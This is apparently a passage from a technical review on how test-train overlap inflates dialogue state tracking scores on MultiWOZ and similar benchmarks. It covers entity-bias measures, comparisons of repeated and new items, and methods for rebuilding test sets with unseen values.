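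Repeated goals are a fault if the test is supposed to measure how a tracker handles new combinations of requests. bAbI was designed to measure this, so none of its test dialogues is based on the same request as a training dialogue. For a service in daily use, some repetition is realistic, because many visitors want a cheap hotel in the centre. Putting all dialogues with the same goal into the same set prevents this overlap.

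The sets also match in which details users give together, and not only for the booking time. These are the full counts by Li and colleagues for messages that give the number of people at a restaurant table:

| Detail in the same message | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| booking time | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| booking day | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| restaurant name | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| food | 2.1% | 1.6% |
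| area | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| price range | 1.5% | 2.4% |

A request such as "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" is ordinary, but requests that combine food with the number of people are rare in both the training and test sets. A tracker that fails on them would lose few points. They may be rare partly because the workers saw their goals a piece at a time and had little reason to mix a search with a booking. If so, the rarity is a fault even for a service that covers only Cambridge, because real customers aren't given their goals in pieces.

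### Measuring entity bias

Coverage does not show how unevenly the values are spread. Qian and colleagues measure this entity bias in two ways. Suppose a slot has R different values, and rᵢ is the share of cases in which value i occurs. The normalised Shannon entropy is

H₁/H₀ = [r₁ log(1/r₁) + … + r_R log(1/r_R)] / log R.

It is 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when one value accounts for every case. The normalised min-entropy uses only the most common value, whose share is r_max:

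H∞/H₀ = log(1/r_max) / log R.

Min-entropy measures more directly how well a tracker can do by guessing. For the train's destination, "cambridge" accounts for about half of the occurrences across 13 values, so the min-entropy is log 2 / log 13 ≈ 0.27. Qian and colleagues report 0.269. Their printed formula takes the maximum of log(1/rᵢ) over all the values, which would select the rarest value and give a result of at least 1. Their table matches the minimum, so the formula is probably a misprint.

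The Shannon entropy for the same slot is much higher, at 0.753. If Cambridge has half the cases and the other 12 stations share the rest equally, the formula gives 0.755. So the bias in this slot comes almost entirely from one very common value, and the Shannon entropy alone would make it look fairly mild.

| Slot | Min-entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| hotel internet | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| train destination | 0.269 | 0.753 |
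| restaurant food | 0.377 | 0.638 |
| hotel name | 0.472 | 0.743 |
| restaurant name | 0.709 | 0.877 |
| train day | 0.947 | 0.999 |

Both measures depend on R, so spelling variants affect them too. Qian and colleagues' table lists a Shannon entropy of 0.225 and a min-entropy of 0.053 for hotel internet, but their counts of "yes", "no" and "free" would give 0.134 and 0.030. The published figures fit a slot with only two values, where "yes" makes up about 96% of the total.

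A tracker can benefit from recalling names it saw in training even when the names are evenly spread. Restaurant names have a min-entropy of 0.709. The database has 110 of them and Goel and colleagues counted 183 labels, so the most common name has a share of 2.5% to 3.6%, depending on which count is used. Guessing that name would almost always be wrong. But 96.8% of the restaurant names in the test set also occur in training, which gives an advantage to a tracker that has learned to recognise them.

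## Comparing scores on repeated and new test items

The easiest way to estimate how much overlap inflates a score is to split the test items into those that overlap with the training set and those that don't, and score each group. This requires only the model's saved predictions, with no new data or retraining. The estimated inflation is the score on the full test set minus the score on the items that don't overlap.

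In *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested a language model that writes quantum-computing programs on 100 problems of one type, 80 of which also occurred in training in some form. One version of the model reproduced the structure of the reference program for 60% of the familiar problems and 35% of the 20 new ones. Its score on all 100 problems was 55%, 20 points higher than its score on the new ones.

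### Sorting the items

For each test item, the researcher finds the most similar training item and counts the test item as overlapping if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, measured similarity by shared words. For two utterances u and v,

R(u, v) = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in u + words in v).

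"Do you have a fever" and "do you have an airsickness" share three of their five words, so R = 6/10 = 0.6. Wen and colleagues calculated R separately for the opening line and the reply, then took the lower value, because a greeting such as "hello" can match even when the replies have nothing in common. They counted any pair above 0.80 as a duplicate. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) uses a similar cut-off and reports that none of its 110 test questions reaches 0.8 against any training question or subtitle, on four measures of similarity.

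If the similarity threshold is too high, reworded duplicates stay among the new items and raise their score, which hides some of the inflation. If it is too low, items that merely look alike count as duplicates, and only the most unusual ones remain in the new group. Counting words can also miss differences in meaning. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, ignored very common words, so their measure gave "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a perfect match. To avoid relying on a single threshold, they calculated separate scores for four bands of similarity, and then for four equal-sized groups ranked by similarity.

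### How many new items are enough

For an accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

On the 20 new problems in Guo and Huang's test, accuracy is 35%, plus or minus 21 points. The gap between familiar and new problems is 25 points, plus or minus about 23, so it could be very small or nearly 50 points. At an accuracy of 50%, reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 items, and reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400.

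Guo and Huang mainly wanted to know whether adding a structured plan to the prompt, with matching training, improved the programs. The gain was 23 points across all 100 problems (interval 13 to 33) and 25 points on the 20 new problems (interval 0 to 50). The estimates are similar, but the result on the new problems alone doesn't rule out that the plan made no difference.

The formula gives too narrow an interval for dialogue turns, because turns from the same dialogue tend to be right or wrong together. A researcher can instead draw whole dialogues at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

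*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a test for whether overlap raises the score. The test compares the score after removing the overlapping items with scores after removing the same number of items at random. On one set of 300 questions, removing the overlapping items lowered a model's score significantly more than random removal did (p < 0.01).

A few odd items can strongly affect the score of a small group. In a dataset for finding gene names, Elangovan and colleagues saw the F1 score rise from 74.5 to 87.1 over the first three bands of similarity to the training data, then drop to 78.5 in the most similar band. That band held only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences, and much of the drop came from six sentences that the model had trained on but hadn't learned to handle.

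### Repeated questions and a lookup baseline

The best-known comparison of this kind is in open-domain question answering, where a model answers factual questions without accompanying text. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA, all of which had random splits without exact duplicates.

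A program could search for repeated answers, but Lewis and colleagues thought it would make too many mistakes with reworded questions, so annotators looked for those. For 1,000 test questions from each dataset, the annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that occurred in training, and 28% to 34% repeated a training question. Of 100 repeats the researchers checked, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches a training question that calls the film "the movie the wall".

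On Natural Questions, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

FiD and RAG search Wikipedia before they answer, while T5-11B and BART rely on what they learned in training. T5-11B did best on repeated questions but was 15 points behind RAG on questions with new answers. T5-11B had also trained on the development set, which Lewis and colleagues didn't check for overlap. Questions with new wording and a repeated answer are the closest counterpart to value overlap in MultiWOZ.

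The last row of the table is a lookup baseline, which returns the answer to the training question most similar to the test question. It can never give a new answer, yet its total is slightly higher than BART's. A cruder version that compares only the words reached 22.2%. Such a baseline shows what a system can score by only repeating training answers, and it needs no similarity threshold. The baseline's score doesn't prove that BART works the same way, although BART's 0.8% on new answers makes this plausible.

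Lookup baselines have since shown the same problem outside language tasks. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) examines a test of how well models pick out molecules that might work as drugs. A program that only ranked molecules by their similarity to active ones in the training set did as well as advanced models of three-dimensional structure.

Some later work on question answering reports a separate score for each of Lewis and colleagues' groups. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (2022) introduces a method that refines a search while the model is answering. On WebQuestions, the method beat the system it builds on by 1.5 points on questions without overlap but did worse on repeated ones, a difference that the total score alone would not show.

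### Repeated sentences and conversations

Elangovan and colleagues tested the language model BERT on biomedical texts and film reviews, and found that the effect of similarity between test and training items varied by task. On the task of finding chemical names in patents, F1 was 85.6 for test sentences with a similarity between 0.25 and 0.5, and 96.7 for those above 0.75. On the task of judging whether a film review was positive, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1% across the four equal-sized similarity groups, with no clear trend.

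They also changed the split of AIMed, a dataset about interactions between proteins. A sentence that names several proteins produces one example for each pair, so a random split can put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept each document entirely in one set and retrained, all three models lost 13 to 14 points of F1. Memorised names can't explain the drop, because placeholders had replaced every protein name. MultiWOZ has the opposite pattern, because its test set repeats names from the training set in new sentences.

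DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles are collections used to train chatbots for general conversation. Wen and colleagues found that 23% of DailyDialog's test items and 34% of OpenSubtitles' were identical to training items. DailyDialog came from websites for learners of English, which probably share teaching material. OpenSubtitles sometimes listed versions of the same film separately, such as the South Korean *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake.

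Removing near-duplicates from the test set reduced a small T5 model's BLEU-2 score from about 34 to 8 on DailyDialog and from 15 to 3 on OpenSubtitles. BLEU-2 measures how many words and word pairs a reply shares with the reference reply. Much of the higher scores must come from memorisation, because casual conversation allows so many different replies. When the input was "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model answered "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which was exactly the reference reply, although the input mentions neither Bob nor a match.

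The overlap also made scores depend on how long a model trained. On the original OpenSubtitles test set, BLEU-2 was still rising after 1,000 passes through the training data. Two earlier papers had reported scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on this dataset, and Wen and colleagues suspect that differences in training time make such scores arbitrary.

Deleting the duplicates from the test sets would have left them much smaller, so Wen and colleagues removed duplicate conversations and films from the whole collection and then made a new split. The cleaned DailyDialog has 6,955 single-turn test items, up from 6,740. On this version, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, which had the best recently reported results, scored 6.7 and 5.4, while T5 scored 8.7 and GPT-2 7.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DialogBERT, which chose its words partly at random, while the other three models always took the most likely word.

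### When new items are also harder

A model can score higher on repeated items than on new ones without having memorised anything, because the repeated items may be easier. Suppose a test has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones, and a model that has memorised nothing gets 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right. Its true score is 64%. If 50 of the easy items also occur in training, the model scores 80% on the repeated items. The new items are the remaining 10 easy ones and the 40 hard ones, and on these it scores (8 + 16)/50 = 48%, which is 32 points lower.

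*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use the results of biology experiments to estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true. In the human genetics part of the test, 53% of the results also appeared as evidence in the training or validation data. Models trained on this data did better on the overlapping items, but so did models never trained on it, so the researchers conclude that most of the gap arose because the overlapping items were easier. Only the part on cancer genes showed a pattern consistent with memorisation, and the effect was tiny.

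A model that never trained on the data can therefore serve as a control:

effect of memorisation ≈ gap for the trained model − gap for the untrained model.

This assumes that easy items help both models equally. The untrained model's general training may also have included public data, in which case the formula gives too low a figure.

New questions in question answering are also harder for several reasons. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, are less likely to be among the new answers. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) separates questions containing a new name from those that combine familiar names and phrases in a new way. On Natural Questions, FiD correctly answered 79% of repeated questions, 48% of those with new names, and 40% of those with new combinations.

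They then took 100 questions with new names and replaced each name with one from the training set, in both the question and the passages FiD had found. FiD gave the same answer to 73 of them. An unfamiliar name seems to be a minor obstacle for a system that can read about it. BART, which has no passages to read, did slightly worse on new names than on new combinations.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether repeated questions used more common patterns, such as "who plays [name] in [title]". FiD did better on common patterns, but the three groups had a similar mix of common and uncommon patterns, so pattern frequency couldn't explain the gap.

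When the mix of easy and hard items differs, researchers can match the groups on difficulty before comparing them. In the example with 60 easy and 40 hard items, the score is 80% on both repeated and new easy items, so the gap disappears. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes measuring difficulty as the share of reference models that get an item right, using models that are older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data. The researcher then resamples the groups until their difficulties match.

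Matching on frequency matters most for names. In a random split, an unseen name is nearly always a rare one, so the fairest comparison is with names that occur only once or twice in training. Heck and colleagues, for example, found that TripPy handled unseen values as well as other rare ones. If they had compared unseen values only with common ones, the effect of rarity would have looked like an effect of novelty.

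A researcher can estimate how the model would have done on repeated items without overlap, instead of dropping them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included test items. When the included items were a random selection, dropping them recovered the clean score. When they were mostly hard items, dropping them left an easier test and gave too high a score. Keeping the results on clean items and filling in predicted results for the others worked better. In the invented example, using the new easy items to predict a score of 80% on the 50 repeated ones brings the overall score back to 64%.

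These corrections account only for the differences that researchers measure, and an unmeasured difference can also hide inflation. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans of city streets, compares 180 test scenes that don't overlap with the training data and 306 that do. Across 36 evaluations, the average difference was at most a third of a point. But 162 of the 180 scenes without overlap came from one of the two survey routes, and most of the overlapping scenes came from the other. If the first route is easier, that could have cancelled out real inflation from the overlap.

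Removing overlapping examples from the training set avoids this problem, because the test items stay the same. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a safety monitor for AI agents, takes this approach after noting that similarity alone can't show whether overlap affects performance. This approach takes more compute because the model has to be retrained.

### Why the comparison fails on MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ has too few unseen values to form a useful second group. Goel and colleagues give the share of unseen values for each slot in the validation set, which has 7,374 user turns. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of turns:

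| Slot | Share of all turns with an unseen value | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| train destination | 0.05% | 4 |
| hotel name | 0.24% | 18 |
| restaurant name | 0.26% | 19 |
| train departure time | 0.72% | 53 |
| any slot | 2.48% | 183 |

An accuracy of 50% on the 18 turns with an unseen hotel name would have a margin of error of 23 points even if the turns were independent. But they may come from only a few dialogues, because an average dialogue has about seven user turns and a name carries over from one turn to the next. Many of the unseen names are also just misspellings, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a tracker would handle a hotel in another town. The test set is no better, since Nekvinda and Dušek counted only 12 new triples in it.

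Re-splitting the data doesn't solve the problem either. *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation* describes an attempt to divide MultiWOZ 2.1 by the names in the system's replies. The overlap, measured by the paper's own formula, fell from 78% to 30%. It probably stayed that high because one conversation often names several places, which makes it hard to keep every name on one side of the split.

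Researchers who wanted unseen values therefore had to create them. Song and colleagues used random strings after finding that 35 of the 37 hotel names in their data occurred in training. *Context-Sensitive Generation Network for Handing Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) uses a modified version of MultiWOZ 2.1 with no unseen values in its validation and test sets. The paper simulates them by removing some of the words in the test values from the training vocabulary and replacing them with "UNK".

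Soltau and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation sets, replacing each value consistently throughout a dialogue. Researchers can then score the same dialogue with its old and new values, so differences between groups of dialogues don't affect the comparison. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies the same principle to language models by comparing each test question with a paraphrase of it. The new version of an item can still be harder than the original, so the choice of replacement values matters.

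## Building a test set with unseen values

Researchers rebuild a test set by replacing the names, places and times in each test dialogue with ones that never occur in training, and changing the labels to match. The rest of the conversation stays the same. Most of this is simple text replacement, but if the new names are odd, or the labels no longer fit the text, scores fall for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

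### Nine steps

Most papers that replace values describe their method in a few sentences. A fuller account comes from Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues (2023), in *OLISIA*, a paper on tracking spoken dialogues. They applied the method to training dialogues, but it works the same way on a test set. With some precautions added, it has nine steps:

1. Start from the version of the dataset with the most reliable test labels, because the new test set will inherit any mistakes in them.
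2. Choose the slots that will take new values in use, such as hotel names, stations and times.
3. For each slot, find a list of new values of the same type, such as a directory of hotels for hotel names.
4. Delete every value that occurs in the training set, in any slot or spelling.
5. Draw a new value for each distinct old value in the dialogue, and record the pairs in one mapping for the whole dialogue.
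6. Shift all the times in the dialogue by the same amount.
7. Apply the mapping to the text of both speakers. Replace longer strings first, and match whole words only.
8. Apply the mapping to the turn labels, which list what the user has added in each turn, and to the accumulated dialogue state.
9. Check by program that no old value remains and that the new values in the labels also occur in the text. Then have people read a sample.

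A single mapping keeps the dialogue consistent. If the user books a hotel and then a taxi to it, both slots get the same new name. If the user switches hotels, the two hotels get different names.

Jacqmin and colleagues replace longer strings first because a hotel or restaurant name can contain the name of a city. Matching whole words matters for short names such as Ely, which also appears at the end of "lovely" and "definitely". The program should also make all the replacements in one pass, or it may change part of a name it has just inserted.

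If people read n randomly chosen dialogues in step 9 and find no faults, the true share of faulty dialogues is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper bound is about 3% for 100 dialogues and 1% for 300.

### One dialogue through all the steps

A traveller wants to get from Cambridge to Birmingham New Street by 16:15 on Friday and books the 13:01 train for three people. The traveller might then ask about a hotel, the Express by Holiday Inn Cambridge, instead of Queens' College, and in the last turn order a taxi from the hotel for 12:15.

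The slots to change are the two stations, the hotel name, the taxi's departure point and the times. The day and the number of people stay the same. The new names can come from the lists Li and colleagues print of values from outside MultiWOZ. Their stations include Oxnard and Fullerton in California, and their hotels include the White Rock Hotel.

A shift of 45 minutes would turn 16:15 into 17:00, a round time that probably occurs in the training set. A shift of 47 minutes gives 17:02. If a search of the training labels finds none of the new times, the mapping is:

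| Old string | New string |
|---|---|
| express by holiday inn cambridge | white rock hotel |
| birmingham new street | fullerton |
| cambridge | oxnard |
| 12:15 | 13:02 |
| 13:01 | 13:48 |
| 16:15 | 17:02 |

If the program replaced "cambridge" first, the hotel's name in the text would become "express by holiday inn oxnard". The program would then find no match for the full old name, so the text would keep this half-changed name while the label became "white rock hotel". A tracker that copied the name from the text would be marked wrong in the last two turns.

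The mapping includes 13:01, even though it appears in no label, so that the system's offer still fits the user's request. If the program moved only the labelled times four hours earlier, the user would ask to arrive by 12:15 and the system would offer a train leaving at 13:01.

The labels change as follows:

| User turn | Added to the state before replacement | Added to the state after replacement |
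|---|---|---|
| 1 | train-destination = birmingham new street; train-arriveby = 16:15 | train-destination = fullerton; train-arriveby = 17:02 |
| 2 | train-day = friday; train-departure = cambridge | train-day = friday; train-departure = oxnard |
| 3 | train-people = 3 | train-people = 3 |
| 4 | hotel-name = express by holiday inn cambridge | hotel-name = white rock hotel |
| 5 | taxi-departure = express by holiday inn cambridge; taxi-leaveat = 12:15 | taxi-departure = white rock hotel; taxi-leaveat = 13:02 |

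The final state has eight values, six of them new. In the last turn the user may say only "from the hotel", so the program has to search the whole dialogue so far for the new name.

People still have to fix the wording that a program misses. If the system had shortened the hotel's name to "the holiday inn", the program would not have replaced it. Qian and colleagues mention a real dialogue in which the speakers talk about the "huntingdon marriott hotel" but the label is "huntingdon marriott". Replacing "huntingdon marriott" with "white rock hotel" would produce "white rock hotel hotel".

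### Four rebuilds of MultiWOZ

Raghu and colleagues built test sets of this kind for two smaller datasets, SMD (in-car dialogues) and CamRest (a set of 676 restaurant dialogues). For each, they made ten test sets in which 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the database's names were new. They picked names at random and replaced every occurrence in the dialogue. This series shows whether a system gets steadily worse as new names are added. The MultiWOZ rebuilds have no such series, although Qian and colleagues cite this work as similar to their own.

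| Rebuild | Slots changed | New values | Range of one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | most slots | invented by hand | whole test set |
| Li and colleagues (value substitution) | any slot whose value only the user has mentioned | two fixed lists | one user turn |
| Qian and colleagues | names, departures and destinations | another dialogue dataset | one dialogue at most |
| Soltau and colleagues | train and bus cities, hotel and restaurant names, times | lists of US places; shifted times | one dialogue |

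Heck and colleagues replaced values by hand with fictional but meaningful names. Their test set has over 1,000 different slot-value pairs, about 84% of them unseen. For slots with at least one unseen value, the average share is 90%. In a later paper, from 2022, they add that each original value has the same replacement throughout the test set.

Replacing each value with the same invented one throughout the test set preserves the skew of the original data. For example, one invented town should replace Cambridge as by far the most common train destination. A tracker can't have learned from training that this town is common, so it gains nothing by guessing. But the result for train destinations then depends heavily on one name, which may be unusually easy or hard to recognise. Drawing a new name for each dialogue avoids this problem.

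Li and colleagues' value substitution method changes one user turn at a time and leaves the earlier turns alone. It replaces a value only if it appears in the user's message but not in the preceding system message. If the system has recommended a restaurant, changing the name in the user's reply could make the conversation incoherent. A value that appears in neither message, such as "yes" for hotel parking, also stays, because there is no text to change along with the label.

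In the Birmingham example, substitution in the second turn might change Friday to "april 14th" and Cambridge to "oxnard". The destination would still be Birmingham New Street and the latest arrival 16:15, because the user gave them in the first turn. The altered turn is the last one in its test item, so no later reply can contradict it. But many values in the accumulated state are still familiar, and a tracker that relies on memory can get those right.

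Li and colleagues draw the new values from one of two lists. The first is meant to hold values that occur in the MultiWOZ test set but not in training. It contains misspellings, as well as fragments such as "street" and "bridge" listed as attraction and restaurant names. When a slot has no unseen values, the method uses familiar ones. The train destinations on this list include "cambridge" and "ely", so the list isn't a reliable test of unseen destinations.

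The second list comes from outside MultiWOZ and is short, with six hotels, six restaurants and eight train destinations. Two thirds of its restaurant booking times use the 12-hour clock, such as "9:34 pm", while MultiWOZ mostly uses the 24-hour clock. A tracker that fails on these 12-hour times may have trouble with the format rather than the unfamiliar time.

Qian and colleagues took their new values from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, another large collection of labelled conversations with booking assistants. For each MultiWOZ slot, they looked for a similar slot there and used values that don't occur in MultiWOZ's training set. An advantage of this source is that its values come from the same kind of dialogue.

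For their spoken-dialogue challenge, DSTC11, Soltau and colleagues drew on by far the largest supply of names, with 12,655 US cities, 1,562 US hotels and 214 restaurants in New York City. They shifted all the times in a dialogue by the same random amount. Their list of slots does not include attraction names. Jacqmin and colleagues, who won the challenge, note that the organisers gave no further details of the replacement.

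Shifting times randomly doesn't guarantee that the new times are unseen. The MultiWOZ 2.1 training set has 203 entries for train departure times. If these were all different minutes of the day, a randomly chosen time would have a 14% chance (203/1,440) of being among them. Checking the shifted times against the training labels, as in the example, removes this risk.

### Names of the wrong type

Replacement values need to be plausible for their slots, such as an unseen town for a train's destination. If a cinema is used instead, the tracker may reject it because it doesn't look like a train destination, even if the tracker hasn't memorised any training values.

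Accounts conflict on whether this happened in the test set that Qian and colleagues built. They write that they matched each slot with a similar one. Heck and colleagues, who tested their own tracker on the set, write in their 2022 paper that all the slots shared the same names, and that streets could become hotels and restaurants could become train stops.

The example dialogues that Qian and colleagues print match their description. "Bridge guest house" becomes "best western of long beach", and a cinema fills an attraction slot. But a few selected examples can't rule out mistakes elsewhere, especially in the train slots.

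Heck and colleagues have indirect evidence for their account. On this test set, the part of their tracker that detects whether a turn contains a value lost 23.3% of its performance for train slots, compared with 6.4% for other slots. They think this is because most of the new names don't look like train stops. Mixed names affect taxi slots less, because a taxi can go to a hotel, a restaurant or a museum.

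However, their earlier tracker also did worst on trains when they tested it on names they had invented. This type of tracker may simply do poorly on trains. The test set is public, so listing the train destinations in its labels would settle the question.

### Implausible requests and broken labels

Even names of the right type can produce strange requests. Li and colleagues' outside list includes hotel stays of 30 to 39 nights and attractions such as Times Square and Mount Rushmore. Two cities drawn at random from the United States may have no train between them. A tracker may fail on such a request because the request is odd, and the score will then overstate how much the tracker relies on memory.

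Drawing each value separately can also produce contradictions. The outside list has 22:42 as a departure time and 20:02 as a latest arrival, so a user could ask for a taxi that leaves more than two hours after it has to arrive. Shifting all the times by the same amount prevents this unless one of them passes midnight. An eight-hour shift turns a 13:01 departure and a 16:15 arrival into 21:01 and 00:15, which puts the arrival on the next day.

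A hotel's name can also be evidence for another slot. A tracker can infer from "Bridge guest house" that the hotel is a guesthouse, but not from "best western of long beach". If nothing else in the dialogue gives the type, replacing the first name with the second leaves the label "guesthouse" without any support in the text.

Qian and colleagues print a dialogue in which their BART tracker gave the wrong name for "hotel kings cross", and the dialogue's label also looks broken. The user asks about only one attraction, "cinelux almaden cinema", but the state labeled correct also lists "saint johns college", which appears nowhere in the printed conversation. The college may be an old value that the replacement failed to remove. Even a tracker that made no mistakes would get this turn wrong under joint goal accuracy.

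Raghu and colleagues found a subtler problem in bAbI, the artificial restaurant bookings. When every restaurant in the database was new, the systems could not tell the new names apart. In one example, the system had suggested a Thai restaurant in Bangkok and the user asked for its address. All four systems they compared gave a different restaurant's address. Trackers that split unfamiliar words into smaller known pieces should have less trouble, because two new names will usually contain different pieces.

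### Changing which details occur together

Replacing values doesn't change the structure of each request, so combinations of details that are rare in MultiWOZ stay rare, such as requests that specify both the type of food and the number of people. Li and colleagues therefore developed a fuller method, CoCo, which writes new user messages with other combinations.

CoCo starts from the turn label and can drop a slot, change a value and add a slot, in that order. One of three lists determines which slots it may add. With the "frequent" list, CoCo can combine the number of people at a restaurant only with the booking day and time. The "rare" list combines the number with the restaurant's name, area, food or price range instead. The "neutral" list allows any sensible combination within the domain.

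A small version of the language model T5 then writes a user message from the new label and the system's previous message. Li and colleagues trained it on the original dialogues. The model produces several candidates, and two filters remove the bad ones:

- The first filter searches for the values in the label and rejects a message that leaves one out. In an example from the paper, it removes a message that fails to mention a party of two.
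- The second filter is a classifier, built on BERT, that predicts which slots a message mentions. It rejects a message that mentions a slot missing from the label, such as an 18:00 booking that the user was not supposed to make.

The second filter is necessary because the T5 model has learned from MultiWOZ to associate the number of people with the booking time. Of the slots the classifier detects, 92.3% are correct, and it finds 93.5% of the slots present, so a few bad messages can still pass. A variant called CoCo+ falls back on value substitution when no candidate passes the filters.

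The new messages combine details in more varied ways. In the original test set, food made up 1.6% of the details that appeared alongside the number of people, compared with 15.6% in a CoCo version. The share made up of booking times fell from 37.7% to 25.2%.

Three people with a background in language processing then judged 100 original turns and the corresponding generated ones. They decided whether each message sounded human and whether its label was correct, and the majority view counted:

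| Messages | Sounds human | Label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiWOZ | 87% | 85% |
| CoCo, original labels | 90% | 91% |
| CoCo, frequent combinations | 90% | 99% |
| CoCo, neutral combinations | 79% | 98% |
| CoCo, rare combinations | 82% | 96% |

With 100 turns in each row, the difference between 87% and 79% could be chance. The label results show more clearly that the generated messages fit their labels better than the original ones do, probably because CoCo writes each message to fit a label. Li and colleagues also point out that they trained the generator on version 2.2, whose labels are cleaner than those of the version 2.1 test set. Only 85% of the original turns match their labels, so a rebuild should start from corrected labels. Simply replacing values would carry over the errors in the other 15%.

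CoCo doesn't test new phrasing to the same extent, because its generator was trained on MultiWOZ users' utterances. When it uses the outside list, it changes values and combinations at the same time, so comparing it with value substitution from the same list helps separate the two effects.

### Splitting the data by value

Researchers can keep some existing values out of the training set instead of inventing new ones. Xu and Hu did this for kinds of food in DSTC2, an older restaurant dataset. *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values* (2019) uses the same method, choosing 26 of the 74 kinds of food at random and discarding every training example whose correct food is one of them.

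Removing training examples to create unseen values leaves the test set's natural dialogues and labels intact, but it shrinks the training set. Xu and Hu had to discard about 27% of their training examples, reducing the total from 11,677 to 8,546. This made 30.4% of the kinds of food in the test set unseen. A tracker trained on less data may do worse even on familiar food. For a fair comparison, researchers can train a second tracker on the original training set with the same number of examples removed at random.

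The method becomes much more expensive when dialogues contain several names. Suppose that a researcher reserves 10% of all names for the test set, and that each dialogue contains three names chosen independently:

| Names in the dialogue | Share of dialogues |
|---|---|
| none of the reserved names | 0.9³ = 72.9% |
| both reserved and other names | 27.0% |
| only reserved names | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

Only about ten of the 10,438 dialogues would contain nothing but reserved names. A strict split would have to discard dialogues that mix reserved and familiar names, while a looser one could put them in the test set. Train stations are even harder to reserve because there are so few of them. Reserving Cambridge alone would remove about half of the train dialogues from training.

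Splits are also easy to get wrong. Raghu and colleagues found that in two of bAbI's five tasks, the names in the ordinary test set didn't occur in training either, so it measured the same thing as the extra test set with new restaurants. On one of these tasks, Mem2Seq scored 74.9% on the ordinary set and 75.2% on the one meant to be harder. Measuring each set's coverage after the split would have revealed the mistake.

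### Collecting new dialogues

Newly collected dialogues can contain new names, phrasing and combinations of requests without being artificial. But they don't remove value overlap unless the collectors also choose new values. DSTC3, a later dataset in the same series as DSTC2, has 87 kinds of food, and *A Robust Data-Driven Approach* counts 75 of them as seen. New conversations based on the same Cambridge database would likewise repeat its 33 hotels.

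Collecting new data is also slow and expensive. Soltau and colleagues write that new spoken conversations between two people would have been ideal for their challenge, but that labelling the dialogue states would have taken too much work. As a compromise, they had crowd workers read the user's side of the rebuilt dialogues and say it aloud in their own words, keeping the names and times so that the labels still applied.

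To make sure that the workers had rephrased the text, the researchers compared each recording's transcript with the original. The transcript had to have at least 60% as many words as the original and a word error rate of at least 45%. Word error rate measures how many words must be changed, added or deleted to turn one text into the other. The workers changed only the user's wording, so the system's side of the conversation and the combinations of details in the users' requests still come from MultiWOZ.

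## What the rebuilt MultiWOZ sets showed, and how much of the fall is memorisation

When researchers tested trackers on rebuilt MultiWOZ sets, joint goal accuracy (JGA) fell every time, usually by about half. Memorisation causes part of this fall, but some of the rebuilt sets contain odd names, new time formats or unusual requests, which could make them harder even for a tracker that had memorised nothing.

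### Scores before and after

All the trackers below were trained on MultiWOZ dialogues with their original values. "DSTC11" is the development set that Soltau and colleagues filled with American cities, hotels and restaurants. The "Qian set" has names that Qian and colleagues took from another dialogue dataset, and the "Heck set" has names that Heck and colleagues invented. For "CoCo+ rare", Li and colleagues changed the values and generated new user messages with unusual combinations of details.

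| Tracker | Rebuilt set | Original JGA | New JGA | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | DSTC11 | 55.4 | 20.8 | 34.6 | 62% |
| D3ST-base | DSTC11 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 32.2 | 59% |
| D3ST-large | DSTC11 | 54.5 | 25.2 | 29.3 | 54% |
| D3ST-XXL | DSTC11 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 14.7 | 25% |
| BART tracker | Qian set | 56.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 52% |
| TripPy | Qian set | 55.3 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 47% |
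| TripPy-R | Qian set | 56.0 | 29.7 | 26.3 | 47% |
| TripPy | Heck set | 55.3 | 40.1 | 15.2 | 27% |
| TripPy-R | Heck set | 56.0 | 42.2 | 13.8 | 25% |
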